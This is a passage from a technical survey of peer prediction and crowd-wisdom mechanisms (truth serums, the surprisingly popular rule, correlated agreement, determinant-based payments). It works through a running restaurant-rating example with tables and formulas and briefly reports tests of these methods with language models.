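In the restaurant example, an honest reference predicts either 71% or 54%. If the reference predicts 71%, the shadow forecast is 100% when the diner reports h and 42% when the diner reports l. The table compares these forecasts with what the diner would believe about the peer after learning what meal the reference had.

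| Diner's meal | Reference's prediction | Diner's belief that the peer had a good meal | Shadow forecast after h | Shadow forecast after l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 71% | 76% | 100% | 42% |
| Good | 54% | 59% | 100% | 7% |
| Bad | 71% | 59% | 100% | 42% |
| Bad | 54% | 48% | 100% | 7% |

In every row, the honest report gives the shadow forecast closer to the diner's belief. The honest report therefore has the lower expected loss under the Brier score, because that loss increases with the squared distance between forecast and belief. The logarithmic score doesn't have this property. It would give a forecast of 100% an infinite penalty if the peer then reported l.

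The argument works for any prior with at least two different kinds of kitchen. A reference who had one good meal predicts 71%. A second good meal would raise that estimate to 76%, and a bad one would lower it to 59%. The reference's prediction therefore always lies between the diner's two possible beliefs, so moving it in the direction of the diner's signal brings it closer to the diner's actual belief than moving it the other way. The argument doesn't require a large population, so honesty is a strict equilibrium with three or more diners. Scores fall between 0 and 2, so no diner ever has to pay.

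Unlike the original, the robust version has an equilibrium that pays more than honesty. If all the diners report h and predict 100%, the shadow forecast is 100% whatever anyone answers, and everyone earns the maximum of 2, while honest diners average about 1.47. For groups of four or more, Witkowski and Parkes suggest that the organiser fix the total budget, leave one randomly chosen person out of the scoring and give that person whatever the others don't earn. Honesty then pays at least as much as any other equilibrium, because the group always receives the same total.

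The method also handles only two possible answers. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals* extends it to more.

### Using the predictions to find the right answer

The truth serum pays individuals based on their own answers and their predictions of others' answers. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the same two reports to decide which answer is correct. It proposes choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

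Their main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know it is a large, historic city in that state. The capital is Harrisburg, and people who know this tend to realise that most others will get it wrong, so they predict a lot of yes votes. Those who vote yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them. Almost everybody therefore predicts a large yes vote, and the actual yes vote falls short of the prediction, which makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

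Giving more weight to confident voters doesn't solve the problem. Prelec and colleagues show this by comparing Philadelphia with a question on which the majority is right, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. They construct a simple model of each in which all the voters reason perfectly:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that yes is correct, before voting | 58% | 33% |
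| Yes votes if yes is correct | 95% | 67% |
| Yes votes if no is correct | 67% | 17% |
| Actual yes votes | 67% | 67% |
| Yes votes predicted by yes voters | 86% | 50% |
| Yes votes predicted by no voters | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

In both models, yes voters are 67% confident and no voters are 83% confident. The votes are also identical, but the correct answers differ, so no method that uses only votes and confidence can get both questions right. The voters' predictions differ between the models, so a method can use them to distinguish the two.

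The general proof for two answers starts from the fact that an answer gets more votes when it is correct than when it is wrong, because people vote for the answer their evidence favours. A voter who isn't certain which answer is correct predicts a vote share between those two levels, so the average prediction for the correct answer is below its actual vote share. Like the truth serum, this method requires a common prior and a large number of respondents, but it also assumes that people answer honestly without being paid to.

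With three or more answers, several can be more popular than predicted, so Prelec and colleagues multiply each answer's votes by a factor. To find the factor for answer k, they divide the share that k's voters predict for each answer i by the share that i's voters predict for k, then add up these ratios over all answers, including k itself. In the Philadelphia model, people who vote no predict 71% for yes, while people who vote yes predict only 14% for no. The adjusted vote for no is 1/3 × (1 + 0.71/0.14) = 2, and the adjusted vote for yes is 2/3 × (1 + 0.14/0.71) = 0.8. The answer no wins with a third of the votes because its voters predicted a much larger share for yes than yes voters predicted for no.

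Prelec and colleagues tested the two-answer rule on 490 items covering state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses of skin lesions and the prices of twentieth-century artworks. The rule made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items where respondents also stated their confidence, it made 36% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24% fewer than a confidence-weighted vote. It made 22% fewer than a method that chose the answer with the highest average confidence, but that difference could be due to chance.

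The art prices show how the rule corrects a shared bias. Most people assume that an unfamiliar painting is cheap, because most paintings are. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of valuing it above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high valuation from 50% to about 25%.

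These results depend on the choice of questions. The state capital test, where errors fell by 48%, consisted of statements that each state's most populous city is its capital, so it included many plausible but false statements, such as that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The general knowledge test deliberately included roughly equal numbers of questions that the majority had got right and wrong in pilot surveys. Errors fell by only 14% on that test, partly because the average prediction was between 40% and 60% on about four-fifths of the questions, so the rule could rarely overturn the majority. Majorities are usually right on ordinary questions, so there are fewer errors to correct. The rule also can't supply information that nobody has, so if the available evidence is misleading, the surprisingly popular answer will be wrong too.

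### Later tests, with people and with language models

Forecasts are a harder test than facts because no respondent can already know the answer. Lee, Danileiko and Vi (2018), in *Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games*, collected predictions of American football results from online workers. They reported, as an exploratory result, that among workers who knew the sport well, the rule beat the most common prediction, confidence-weighted predictions, media experts and a statistical rating system. Lee and colleagues later disclosed in a corrigendum that a coding error had affected the scores of participants who rated themselves extremely knowledgeable, so the original comparison is unreliable. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, also tested the rule on forecasts, with some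 success.

The surprisingly popular rule has done worse when the respondents are language models. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 335 yes-or-no questions about common sense, reading comprehension, expert knowledge and future events. They asked each model for its own answer and for the percentage of language models that would say yes, and drew 25 samples from each model. Neither the rule nor any of four other ways of combining the answers consistently beat a single sample, and none did better than chance on future events.

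The most striking result came from the 35 expert questions, drawn from a benchmark named Humanity's Last Exam, where choosing the surprisingly *un*popular answer across the five models was right 80% of the time. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues report in an appendix that the normal rule produced large gains on these questions, but their table contradicts this. When they applied the rule to samples from a single model, it was right only 8% to 29% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

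Their explanation is that the rule needs a minority who know the truth and foresee the majority's mistake. Language models rarely divide this way because they tend to make the same errors. The models even agreed more often than chance when asked to choose a letter after reading a string of random characters. They also predicted each other's answers much better than they judged which answers were correct. All five models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, which might better foresee other models' mistakes.

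Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, give a theoretical reason to expect the surprisingly popular rule to do poorly even when models' errors are independent. They shuffle the answer options so that each is equally likely to be correct in advance, and assume that every model does at least as well as guessing. They prove that the correct answer's average lead is then no larger under the surprisingly popular rule than under a majority vote. In a simulation with four models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, the majority vote got 85% of two-option questions right and the surprisingly popular rule got 80%.

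A small example from the paper shows why. Two models are always right and two guess. When both guessers choose the wrong answer, the vote is tied. The two reliable models always agree, so each one's vote is perfectly predictable from the other's. The rule therefore discounts their votes as unsurprising and picks the wrong answer. With few voters and no shared bias to correct, the rule penalizes models for agreeing even when they agree because they are right. The comparison differs slightly from the one that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues made, because Ai and colleagues calculate the models' predictions from how often the models agree across many questions, rather than asking the models for them.

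A related idea has worked better where common beliefs are often false. *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) applies the idea to a single model's written answers. Choosing the surprisingly likely answer raised accuracy by up to 24 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of popular misconceptions.

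## Correlated agreement and payment across many tasks (2013–2016)

When people each judge several similar things, an organiser can work out how common each answer is without asking them for predictions, which the truth serum requires. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, used this idea to fix output agreement for questions with two answers. They had in mind online workers who screen images for adult content and students who grade each other's work. In both jobs, approving everything takes no effort and usually matches other people's answers.

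### Subtracting the agreement that would happen anyway

Suppose each diner now visits several restaurants. Every kitchen has the same probabilities as before, and one kitchen's quality has no bearing on another's. Two diners have both been to restaurant A, the first has also been to B, and the second has also been to C. The site then does the following:

1. It pays each diner 1 if their reports on A match.
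2. It deducts 1 from each if the first diner's report on B matches the second diner's report on C.

The diners don't know in advance which restaurants the site will use for which step.

If everyone always reports h, the reports on A match, but so do the reports on B and C, so each diner earns 1 − 1 = 0. Diners who report by tossing a coin also earn zero on average. Both diners still average zero if only one of them ignores the meals, because that diner's reports are no more likely to match the other's at the same restaurant than at different ones.

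Honest diners earn more. Their reports on A match with probability 0.4625 + 0.1625 = 0.625, and their reports on B and C match with probability 0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545. Their average payment is the difference, 0.08.

The deduction also removes the incentive to hide a bad meal. A disappointed diner still thinks there is a 54% chance that the other diner had a good meal at the same restaurant, but the chance of a good meal at some other restaurant is 65%. Over a series of restaurants, each report counts once towards a match and once towards a deduction, so reporting h earns 0.54 − 0.65 = −0.11 on average and reporting l earns 0.46 − 0.35 = 0.11.

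Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium and that no equilibrium pays more, even if some raters are better than others. Every way of turning a meal into a report is a mixture of four strategies: reporting honestly, swapping h and l, always reporting h, and always reporting l. A diner who uses either of the last two earns nothing, whatever the other diner does. An honest diner paired with a swapper loses 0.08. Two diners therefore earn the most when both are honest or both swap. These two cases must pay the same when the organiser doesn't know the prior.

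The average payment for honesty can also be written as

2 × Pr(good kitchen) × Pr(poor kitchen) × (0.85 − 0.45)² = 0.08

It shrinks when most restaurants are alike. If 90% of kitchens were good, it would be only 0.03, so the site would have to scale up the payments.

Raters could still all agree to make no effort and earn nothing. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that a few trusted raters are enough to prevent this equilibrium, even if the site doesn't know who they are. A rater gains from careful work whenever the peer is a trusted rater, and never gains from tossing a coin. But relying on a few trusted raters requires large payments. If forming an opinion costs a diner $1, the site has to pay at least $12.50 per point when everyone else is honest, and at least $125 when only one peer in ten is trustworthy and the rest toss coins.

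The deduction also changes what borderline graders report in the essay model of Frongillo and colleagues, where output agreement leads everyone to report "low". With the deduction, a grader at the teacher's threshold of 0.1 sees a 48% chance that a peer reports "high" on this essay and a 47% chance on another essay, and so prefers to report "high". The threshold falls until it reaches zero and stays there, with graders marking half the essays "high". The reports remain informative, but the teacher can't choose the threshold.

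### The Delta matrix and the sign rule

With more than two possible answers, exact matching gives graders a new reason to misreport. Two graders who score essays from 1 to 5 often choose neighbouring grades. They would match more often, and earn more, if they agreed to report 1 whenever they thought an essay deserved 1 or 2.

Shnayder, Agarwal, Frongillo and Parkes solve this in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* by changing what counts as agreement. Their mechanism, correlated agreement, starts from a table called the Delta matrix. For each pair of signals i and j, it contains

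Δ(i, j) = Pr(first rater sees i and second sees j) − Pr(i) × Pr(j)

An entry is positive if the pair turns up more often on the same task than on two unrelated tasks. The restaurant example gives:

| | Second diner: h | Second diner: l |
|---|---|---|
| First diner: h | 0.4625 − 0.4225 = +0.04 | 0.1875 − 0.2275 = −0.04 |
| First diner: l | 0.1875 − 0.2275 = −0.04 | 0.1625 − 0.1225 = +0.04 |

The sign rule gives a pair of reports a score of 1 if its entry is positive and 0 otherwise. The payment is the score of the two reports on a shared task minus the score of two reports on unrelated tasks. In the restaurant example, only hh and ll have positive entries, so the payment is the same as Dasgupta and Ghosh's. For graders, a 1 and a 2 may also count as agreeing, in which case a grader has no reason to report a 2 as a 1.

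A rater's expected payment is the sum of all the Delta entries, each multiplied by the score for the reports that its pair of signals produces. When both raters are honest, the score is 1 for every positive entry and 0 for every negative one, so the expected payment here is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. No other strategies can earn more, because every score is 0 or 1. If one rater always gives the same answer, the score depends only on the other's signal, so the expected payment is a sum of whole columns of the table. Each column adds up to zero, so the expected payment is zero.

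The organiser needs to know only the signs of the entries, so raters can differ somewhat as long as every pair has the same pattern of signs.

A less accurate rater can earn more than a more accurate one. With two answers and conditionally independent signals, a rater's average payment against a given honest peer is proportional to the difference between how often the rater reports h for good kitchens and how often for poor ones. Suppose 90% of kitchens are good. A critic who reports h for 95% of good kitchens and 60% of poor ones is right about 90% of the time, and the difference is 35 points. A critic who reports h for 80% of good kitchens and 20% of poor ones is right only 80% of the time but earns more, because the difference is 60 points. Liu and Wei (2020), in *Incentives for Federated Learning*, used correlated agreement to pay people for contributing classifiers trained on their own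 data. They prove that the more accurate classifier earns more if the two true labels are equally common, the classifiers are conditionally independent and only identical labels count as agreement.

### Strong and informed truthfulness

Shnayder and colleagues distinguish two guarantees. A mechanism is strongly truthful if honesty pays strictly more than any other combination of strategies, except those in which everyone relabels their signals in the same way. It is informed truthful if no combination of strategies pays more than honesty, and any combination in which somebody ignores their signal pays strictly less. Correlated agreement is always informed truthful but only sometimes strongly truthful.

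An example with three answers shows the difference. Two workers label pictures as ape, monkey or leopard. Each worker sees an ape 20% of the time, a monkey 20% and a leopard 60%, and they sometimes disagree about which kind of primate is in the picture. Suppose the Delta matrix is:

| | Ape | Monkey | Leopard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ape | +0.06 | +0.04 | −0.10 |
| Monkey | +0.04 | +0.06 | −0.10 |
| Leopard | −0.10 | −0.10 | +0.20 |

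If the organiser pays only for exact matches, honest workers average 0.06 + 0.06 + 0.20 = 0.32. Workers who call every monkey an ape also collect the two entries of 0.04 and average 0.40. Correlated agreement removes this advantage by counting ape and monkey as agreement, so honest workers average 0.40 too. But workers still lose nothing by merging the two labels, because the rows for ape and monkey have the same pattern of signs and the mechanism scores the two answers identically.

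The tie matters if distinguishing apes from monkeys takes extra effort, because the mechanism doesn't reward that effort. The theory doesn't cover this case, since it assumes that a worker makes either full effort or none.

No mechanism that subtracts one table score from another is strongly truthful here, even if the organiser knows the exact Delta entries and can choose any score for each pair of labels. For honesty to pay more than one worker swapping ape and monkey, exact matches on the two primates must score more on average than mixed pairs. But honesty must also pay more than both workers calling every primate an ape, and more than both calling every primate a monkey. Beating both of those plans requires mixed pairs to score more on average than exact matches, which contradicts the first requirement.

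Such patterns were common in the 325,523 peer assessments that Shnayder and colleagues examined, which covered 104 questions from 17 online courses. Paying for exact matches is strongly truthful when seeing one grade makes every other grade less likely. This held for only about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none with more. Correlated agreement was strongly truthful for roughly half of all questions, leaving aside ties in which two raters relabel grades in different ways.

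### Learning the signs from the reports

Correlated agreement works with as few as two raters and three tasks if the organiser knows the signs. If not, the organiser can estimate them. Shnayder and colleagues split the tasks at random into two halves, estimate a Delta matrix from the reports on each half, and use it to score the other half. A rater's reports on a task therefore never affect the matrix used to score that task.

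Raters can't gain much by distorting the table as a whole, because honest raters scored with the correct signs already collect every positive entry. Even raters who could choose the table couldn't earn more than that, so the only loss comes from estimation errors.

The number of tasks that guarantees a small loss is of the order of

n³ × log(1/δ) / ε²

where n is the number of possible answers, ε is the most that anyone could gain over honesty, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Doubling the number of answers multiplies the requirement by eight. For five grades, a gain of at most 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 37,000 tasks, before a constant that the proof leaves unspecified. This is a worst-case figure. A wrong sign does little harm when the true entry is close to zero, and large entries are easy to get right. With two answers there is nothing to learn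 as long as the raters' signals are positively correlated.

### The peer truth serum

Another way to handle many answers is to pay only for exact matches, and to pay more when the matched answer is rare. Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic do this in *Peer Truth Serum*. A participant who reports x earns C / R(x) if a peer also reports x, and nothing otherwise, where C is a constant and R(x) is the published share of earlier reports that were x.

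Suppose the restaurant site publishes 65% as the share of good meals and sets C to 1. Matching on h pays 1/0.65 ≈ 1.54, and matching on l pays 1/0.35 ≈ 2.86. A disappointed diner expects 1.33 from reporting l and 0.82 from reporting h. A satisfied diner expects 1.09 from h and 0.82 from l. Someone who hasn't eaten anywhere expects 1 from either report. These last two expected payments must be equal, because if one answer paid more to people who knew nothing, it would also pay more to people whose meals had barely changed their minds, whether those meals were good or bad.

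Honesty is an equilibrium under what Faltings and colleagues call the self-predicting condition. The answer a participant observes must be the one whose probability rises most in proportion:

Pr(x|x) / Pr(x) > Pr(y|x) / Pr(y), for every other answer y

Here Pr(y|x) is the probability that someone who observed x assigns to a peer having observed y. The condition is much easier to meet than the one for output agreement. With two answers, any positive correlation is enough. Participants also don't have to revise their beliefs in the same way as one another, as they do in the method of Miller and colleagues.

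The published shares don't have to be exact. With these diners, honest reporting is an equilibrium whenever the published share of good meals is between 54% and 71%. At 50%, disappointed diners would do better by reporting h, but these false reports, which Faltings and colleagues call "helpful", would push the share back up towards 65%.

Diners can still earn more by all giving the same report than by being honest. If everyone reports l while the published share stays at 35%, each diner earns 2.86, whereas honest diners earn 1.18 on average. Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca (2016), in *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum*, fix this by calculating R from the current reports on many similar tasks and subtracting 1 from every payment. If everyone reports l, its share is 100% and each diner earns 1/1 − 1 = 0, while honest diners earn 0.18 on average.

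This version can also separate apes from monkeys. In the example, a worker who sees an ape puts the chance that the peer also saw an ape at 50%, which is 2.5 times the usual 20%, and the chance that the peer saw a monkey at 40%, which is twice the usual 20%. Honest workers earn 0.93 on average, compared with 0.83 for workers who merge the two labels. The impossibility result for score tables doesn't apply because this payment divides by a share that depends on everyone's reports. If workers report both animals as "ape", that label becomes twice as common and each match on it pays half as much.

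Radanovic and colleagues also calculate how many tasks this takes. With two tasks, their mechanism is equivalent to Dasgupta and Ghosh's and has the same trouble with related answers. By their formula, the ape and monkey example needs 11 tasks. If the rarest answer made up 5% of reports instead of 20%, the same overlap between answers would require about 40 tasks. These numbers are far smaller than the worst-case bound for learning the signs, but they depend on the self-predicting condition, which correlated agreement doesn't need.

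Under both mechanisms, honesty earns the most only on average. Zhang and colleagues point out that always reporting the rarest answer gives the best chance of the top payment from the peer truth serum. In the restaurant example, that chance is 35% per restaurant, compared with 16% for an honest diner, so someone who gets a bonus only for a very high score may prefer to lie. One remedy is to treat the score as the chance of winning a fixed prize. Honesty is then best for anyone who prefers winning to losing, but the lottery adds luck, so it is harder to tell from the results who worked hard.

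### What the tasks and raters have to be like

All these mechanisms assume that the tasks look alike before anyone does them. Suppose one restaurant is so famous that even a diner who had a bad meal there thinks there is a 73% chance that another guest was happy. If 65% of meals elsewhere are good, reporting h earns 0.73 − 0.65 = 0.08 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, and the honest report loses 0.08. The site should therefore compare famous restaurants only with each other.

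The proofs for correlated agreement also assume that each rater uses one strategy for all tasks. Otherwise, two diners could agree to report h for odd-numbered restaurants and l for even-numbered ones. They would always match on a shared restaurant but only about half the time on unrelated ones, and so earn about 0.5 without trying the food. Zheng, Yu and Chen (2021) explain in *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* that the assumption is usually justified because the organiser can shuffle the tasks, so that raters can't tell them apart. Shnayder and colleagues prove that if each rater sees the tasks in a different random order, changing strategy from task to task earns no more than using the average of those strategies throughout.

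Their proof still assumes that each report depends only on the signal from the same task. But a rater might look at all their signals before adjusting the reports, perhaps to keep a plausible balance of h and l. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (2026) allows for such strategies in its analysis of a later mechanism.

The hardest assumption to meet is that signals are correlated only through what the organiser wants to know. Suppose half the restaurants have white tablecloths, and diners report h for those and l for the rest. Their reports always match on a shared restaurant and match half the time on unrelated ones, so these diners earn an average of 0.5 under correlated agreement, while honest diners earn 0.08. Shuffling doesn't help, because the tablecloths stay with the restaurant. Reporting a cue that everyone sees identically pays less than honesty only if fewer than about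 4% or more than about 96% of restaurants have it. The peer truth serum that uses current reports is even more vulnerable, because reporting such a cue earns an average of 1 however rare the cue is, while honesty earns 0.18.

Gao and colleagues raised this problem of signals that take little effort to observe. Shnayder and colleagues accept that it is "seemingly pervasive". They answer that raters have no reason to switch to another signal if the positive Delta entries for the intended signal add up to more than those for any other. An organiser can't easily check this condition, since it involves every feature that raters might notice. Radanovic and colleagues advise using batches of tasks that look very similar on the surface, and they think most crowdsourcing work qualifies. Such similarity is plausible for readings from identical sensors, but much less so for essays.

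## Payments based on mutual information (2016–2025)

Most of the payments described so far reward reports that help to predict other people's reports. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) turns this into a general principle. It proposes paying each participant the mutual information between their reports and a peer's, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Altering reports can destroy this information but can't create any, so honest reporting earns the most.

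### Why altering reports doesn't pay

Like the Delta matrix, mutual information compares how often each pair of reports occurs on the same task with how often it would occur if the reports were unrelated. The best-known measure, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, is

I(X; Y) = Σ Pr(i, j) × ln[Pr(i, j) / (Pr(i) × Pr(j))], summed over all pairs of reports

Another measure, total variation, adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities and halves the total.

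Kong and Schoenebeck allow any measure that is zero for unrelated reports and satisfies the data-processing inequality. If X is what a participant saw, X′ is a report based only on X, and Y is the peer's report, then

I(X′; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

The table shows what happens when one diner alters their reports and the other is honest.

| First diner's strategy | Shannon information | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
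| Honest | 0.015 | 0.080 |
| Flips a random 10% of reports | 0.009 | 0.064 |
| Always reports h | 0 | 0 |
| Swaps h and l | 0.015 | 0.080 |

The inequality holds whatever Y is, so honesty is a dominant strategy. With a symmetric measure, a diner who alters their reports can't raise the peer's payment either. As before, a diner who relabels their reports is paid the same as for honest ones.

Correlated agreement is the total variation case. In the restaurant example, the absolute values of the Delta entries add up to 0.16, and half of that is the 0.08 that honest diners earn. The two payments can differ when somebody lies. If the peer swaps h and l, an honest diner loses 0.08 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment but would earn 0.08 from a payment equal to the total variation.

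The method of Miller and colleagues also fits the framework. Without any report, the site's best forecast is a 65% chance that the next diner will report h, which has an average logarithmic score of −0.647. An honest report raises the average to −0.632. The improvement, 0.015, is the Shannon information.

The organiser has to estimate the probabilities from the reports. Suppose the site calculates the Shannon information from the frequencies at two restaurants. The result is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 if each diner reported one h and one l, and zero otherwise. Diners who choose their ratings by tossing coins average 0.17, while honest diners average only 0.15 because they more often give both restaurants the same rating. Zhang and colleagues add that a participant who has seen the same signal on every task is sure to earn zero by being honest, but might earn something by changing a few reports. These estimation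 errors shrink as the number of tasks grows, but Kong and Schoenebeck's proof that honesty is dominant requires infinitely many tasks.

### The determinant mechanism

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, found a measure that needs only a few. It uses the determinant of the table of joint probabilities, which for two answers is

Pr(hh) × Pr(ll) − Pr(hl) × Pr(lh) = 0.4625 × 0.1625 − 0.1875² = 0.04

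The determinant is zero when the reports are unrelated. With two possible answers, the mechanism works as follows:

1. Two diners rate the same four restaurants, and the site divides the restaurants into two batches of two.
2. For each batch, the site counts how often each pair of reports occurred and puts the counts in a table.
3. The site calculates the determinant of each table.
4. Each diner receives the product of the two determinants.

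The determinant for a batch is 1 if one restaurant got hh and the other ll, −1 if one got hl and the other lh, and 0 otherwise. Its average is therefore 2 × 0.4625 × 0.1625 − 2 × 0.1875² = 0.08, twice the determinant of the probabilities. Since the batches are independent, the average payment is 0.08² = 0.0064.

A diner who alters their reports multiplies the determinant by

Pr(report h | good meal) − Pr(report h | bad meal)

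For a diner who flips 10% of reports, the multiplier is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The determinant of the probabilities falls from 0.04 to 0.032, and the average payment falls from 0.0064 to 0.0041. The multiplier is 0 for a diner who always reports h and −1 for one who swaps the labels. It always lies between −1 and 1, so honesty is best whatever the peer does. With more than two answers, the multiplier is itself a determinant, and only relabelling keeps it at 1 or −1.

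Because the site multiplies two determinants, it also doesn't have to know whether the diners' tastes agree. In Kong's illustration, two people with opposite tastes have determinants of −6 and −4, and each earns 24. Squaring the determinant of one batch would also remove the minus sign, but it would reward patterns that arise by chance, so coin-tossers would average 0.25 and honest diners 0.22. With separate batches, the coin-tossers' gains and losses average out to zero.

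A fixed number of tasks is enough because the squared determinant is a polynomial in the entries of the joint table. The probability of any sequence of reports is a product of these entries, one for each task, so the average of any payment based on T tasks is a polynomial of degree at most T. With C possible answers, the squared determinant has degree 2C, so it takes 2C tasks, or four when there are two answers. Shannon information contains a logarithm and total variation contains absolute values, so neither is a polynomial, and no fixed number of tasks gives exactly the right average. Correlated agreement can use a few tasks if the organiser knows the signs of the Delta entries, because the absolute values then disappear.

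Participants only have to believe that the tasks are alike. They don't need to share a prior, and the organiser doesn't need to know their priors.

### The cost in variance

The payment is very noisy. With four restaurants, an honest diner gets nothing 95% of the time, gains a point 2.8% of the time and loses one 2.1% of the time. The standard deviation is 0.22, about 34 times the average payment. The ratio is about nine for Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment. If forming an opinion of each restaurant costs a diner $1, the site has to pay at least $625 per point, compared with $12.50 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme.

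The average payment falls further when there are more possible answers. In the example with apes, monkeys and leopards, honest workers earn an average of 0.00014 points for labeling six pictures. But a worker who calls every monkey an ape earns zero on average, while under correlated agreement that worker would earn as much as an honest one.

Kong's payment depends on how the tasks are split into batches. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, derive the lowest-variance version, which depends only on how often each pair of reports occurs. With four restaurants, this version is the average of Kong's payment over the three ways of pairing them, which reduces the standard deviation from 0.22 to 0.16.

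With enough tasks, the payments can also rank participants when the true answers are unknown. Kong proves that if at least three participants give informative reports and their signals are conditionally independent, differences in average payment are proportional to differences in quality, defined as the squared determinant of the joint distribution matrix of a participant's reports and the truth. As under correlated agreement, the critic who was right 80% of the time would rank above the one who was right 90%.

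Shared cues are an even bigger problem here than under correlated agreement. The determinant is 0.25 for the diners who rate restaurants by their tablecloths. Because the payment depends on the square of the determinant, they earn 39 times as much as honest diners, compared with about six times under correlated agreement.

Kong's proof, like those for correlated agreement, assumes that participants use one strategy for every task. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* shows that honesty is still a best response for a diner who looks at all four meals before reporting on any, as long as the other diners each use a single strategy throughout. If the diner's two meals in a batch were alike, no pair of reports earns anything on average. If they differed, the diner can either match the meals or reverse them, and matching in both batches is as good as anything else. But two diners who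 both report h, l, h, l regardless of their meals earn a full point each time, so shuffling the restaurants matters here too.

### What the reports can't reveal

Later work shows that some of these limits apply to every payment of this kind. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) considers all payments that use a fixed number of tasks, average zero for unrelated reports and never reward a participant for altering reports. If each participant chooses from C possible answers, any such payment that isn't always zero on average needs at least 2C tasks. For two answers and four or five tasks, Aznag and colleagues prove that the squared determinant is the only possible measure, apart from changes of scale. With six tasks, other measures exist, and *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) had already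 constructed a wider family of suitable measures.

If the participants choose from different numbers of possible answers, the one with more options earns zero on average. Suppose one diner gives one to five stars and the other reports only h or l. Kong first proves that the star-rater must earn zero on average when using only some of the five ratings. Any pattern of star ratings is an altered version of one that uses just two ratings, and altering reports can't raise the payment, so the star-rater's average payment is always zero.

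Reports can be statistically related and still earn nothing on average. Suppose essay graders choose from "good", "okay" and "fail", and a grader who sees an "okay" essay has beliefs about the peer's report exactly halfway between those of graders who see a good essay and a failing one. The determinant is then zero, and every other payment in Kong's class also averages zero.

There are two ways around these limits. Kong gives a four-task payment that works for any number of answers, provided that participants only relabel their signals, ignore them or mix these two strategies. Merging labels can still raise the average payment, from 0.090 to 0.120 when one worker does so in the ape and monkey example. Aznag and colleagues instead let the number of tasks vary at random. One of their measures, based on how much a report improves a forecast of the peer's report, needs fewer than three tasks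 on average, but a particular case may need many more.

Zheng and colleagues study what an organiser can elicit if honesty must be strictly better than every deviation, including relabelling. Their main result covers payments that score each of a participant's reports separately. With two possible answers, such a payment sets a cutoff. A diner does better by reporting h if they put the chance that the peer reports h above the cutoff, and by reporting l otherwise. Output agreement sets the cutoff at 50%. This fails because satisfied diners put the chance at 71% and disappointed diners put it at 54%, so both do better by reporting h. Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment sets the cutoff at the overall share of h reports, 65%, which lies between the two estimates, so both groups do better by reporting honestly. Having many tasks helps because the organiser can adjust the cutoff to the observed share.

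With more answers, the cutoff becomes a set of flat boundaries that divide all possible beliefs into regions, one for each answer. Zheng and colleagues prove that honesty can be strictly best if and only if such boundaries separate the beliefs behind different answers, and the parameters that define the boundaries change linearly with the overall shares of the peers' reports. This must hold for every prior the organiser considers possible.

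For payments of any kind, they prove a weaker requirement for strict truthfulness. Given the pattern of joint reports with one participant's labels removed, the organiser must be able to restore the labels. This is impossible without some knowledge of the prior, so the determinant mechanism, which uses none, can't be strictly truthful.

Suppose a kitchen can be poor, average or good, and a site wants only a summary of each diner's beliefs, the kitchen's expected quality. If two diners' signals are conditionally independent and the site doesn't know the prior, no payment that scores reports separately can elicit that estimate alone. The site has to ask each diner for the probability of each type of kitchen.

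### Signals with very many values

Counting pairs of reports works badly when the same report rarely occurs twice. Schoenebeck and Yu (2020), in *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, give the example of drivers who report their travel times on a route. Grouping the times into a few answers isn't safe, because the determinant mechanism generally stops being truthful when participants have to round a continuous signal.

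They solve this by learning a scoring function that takes two reports and indicates whether they came from the same task or different ones. The payment rises with the function's scores for reports on the same day's journey and falls with its scores for reports on different days. The best possible function yields exactly the mutual information, and any other function yields less. For total variation, the best function is the sign rule of correlated agreement, so that mechanism is again a special case.

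Mistakes in learning the scoring function can therefore only lower the average payment. This method gives participants no reason to mislead the organiser about that function, unlike the estimate from two restaurants, which rewarded coin-tossing.

The method needs less data when the organiser knows the general form of the signals. Suppose each driver's time is the day's typical time plus a personal deviation, both normally distributed with equal variance. Two drivers' times then have a correlation of 0.5, and their Shannon mutual information is −½ ln(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 0.14. The organiser needs to learn only the mean, variance and correlation. The organiser could also train a model to predict one driver's time from everyone else's and use its predictions in the payment, which helps when many individual reports are poor.

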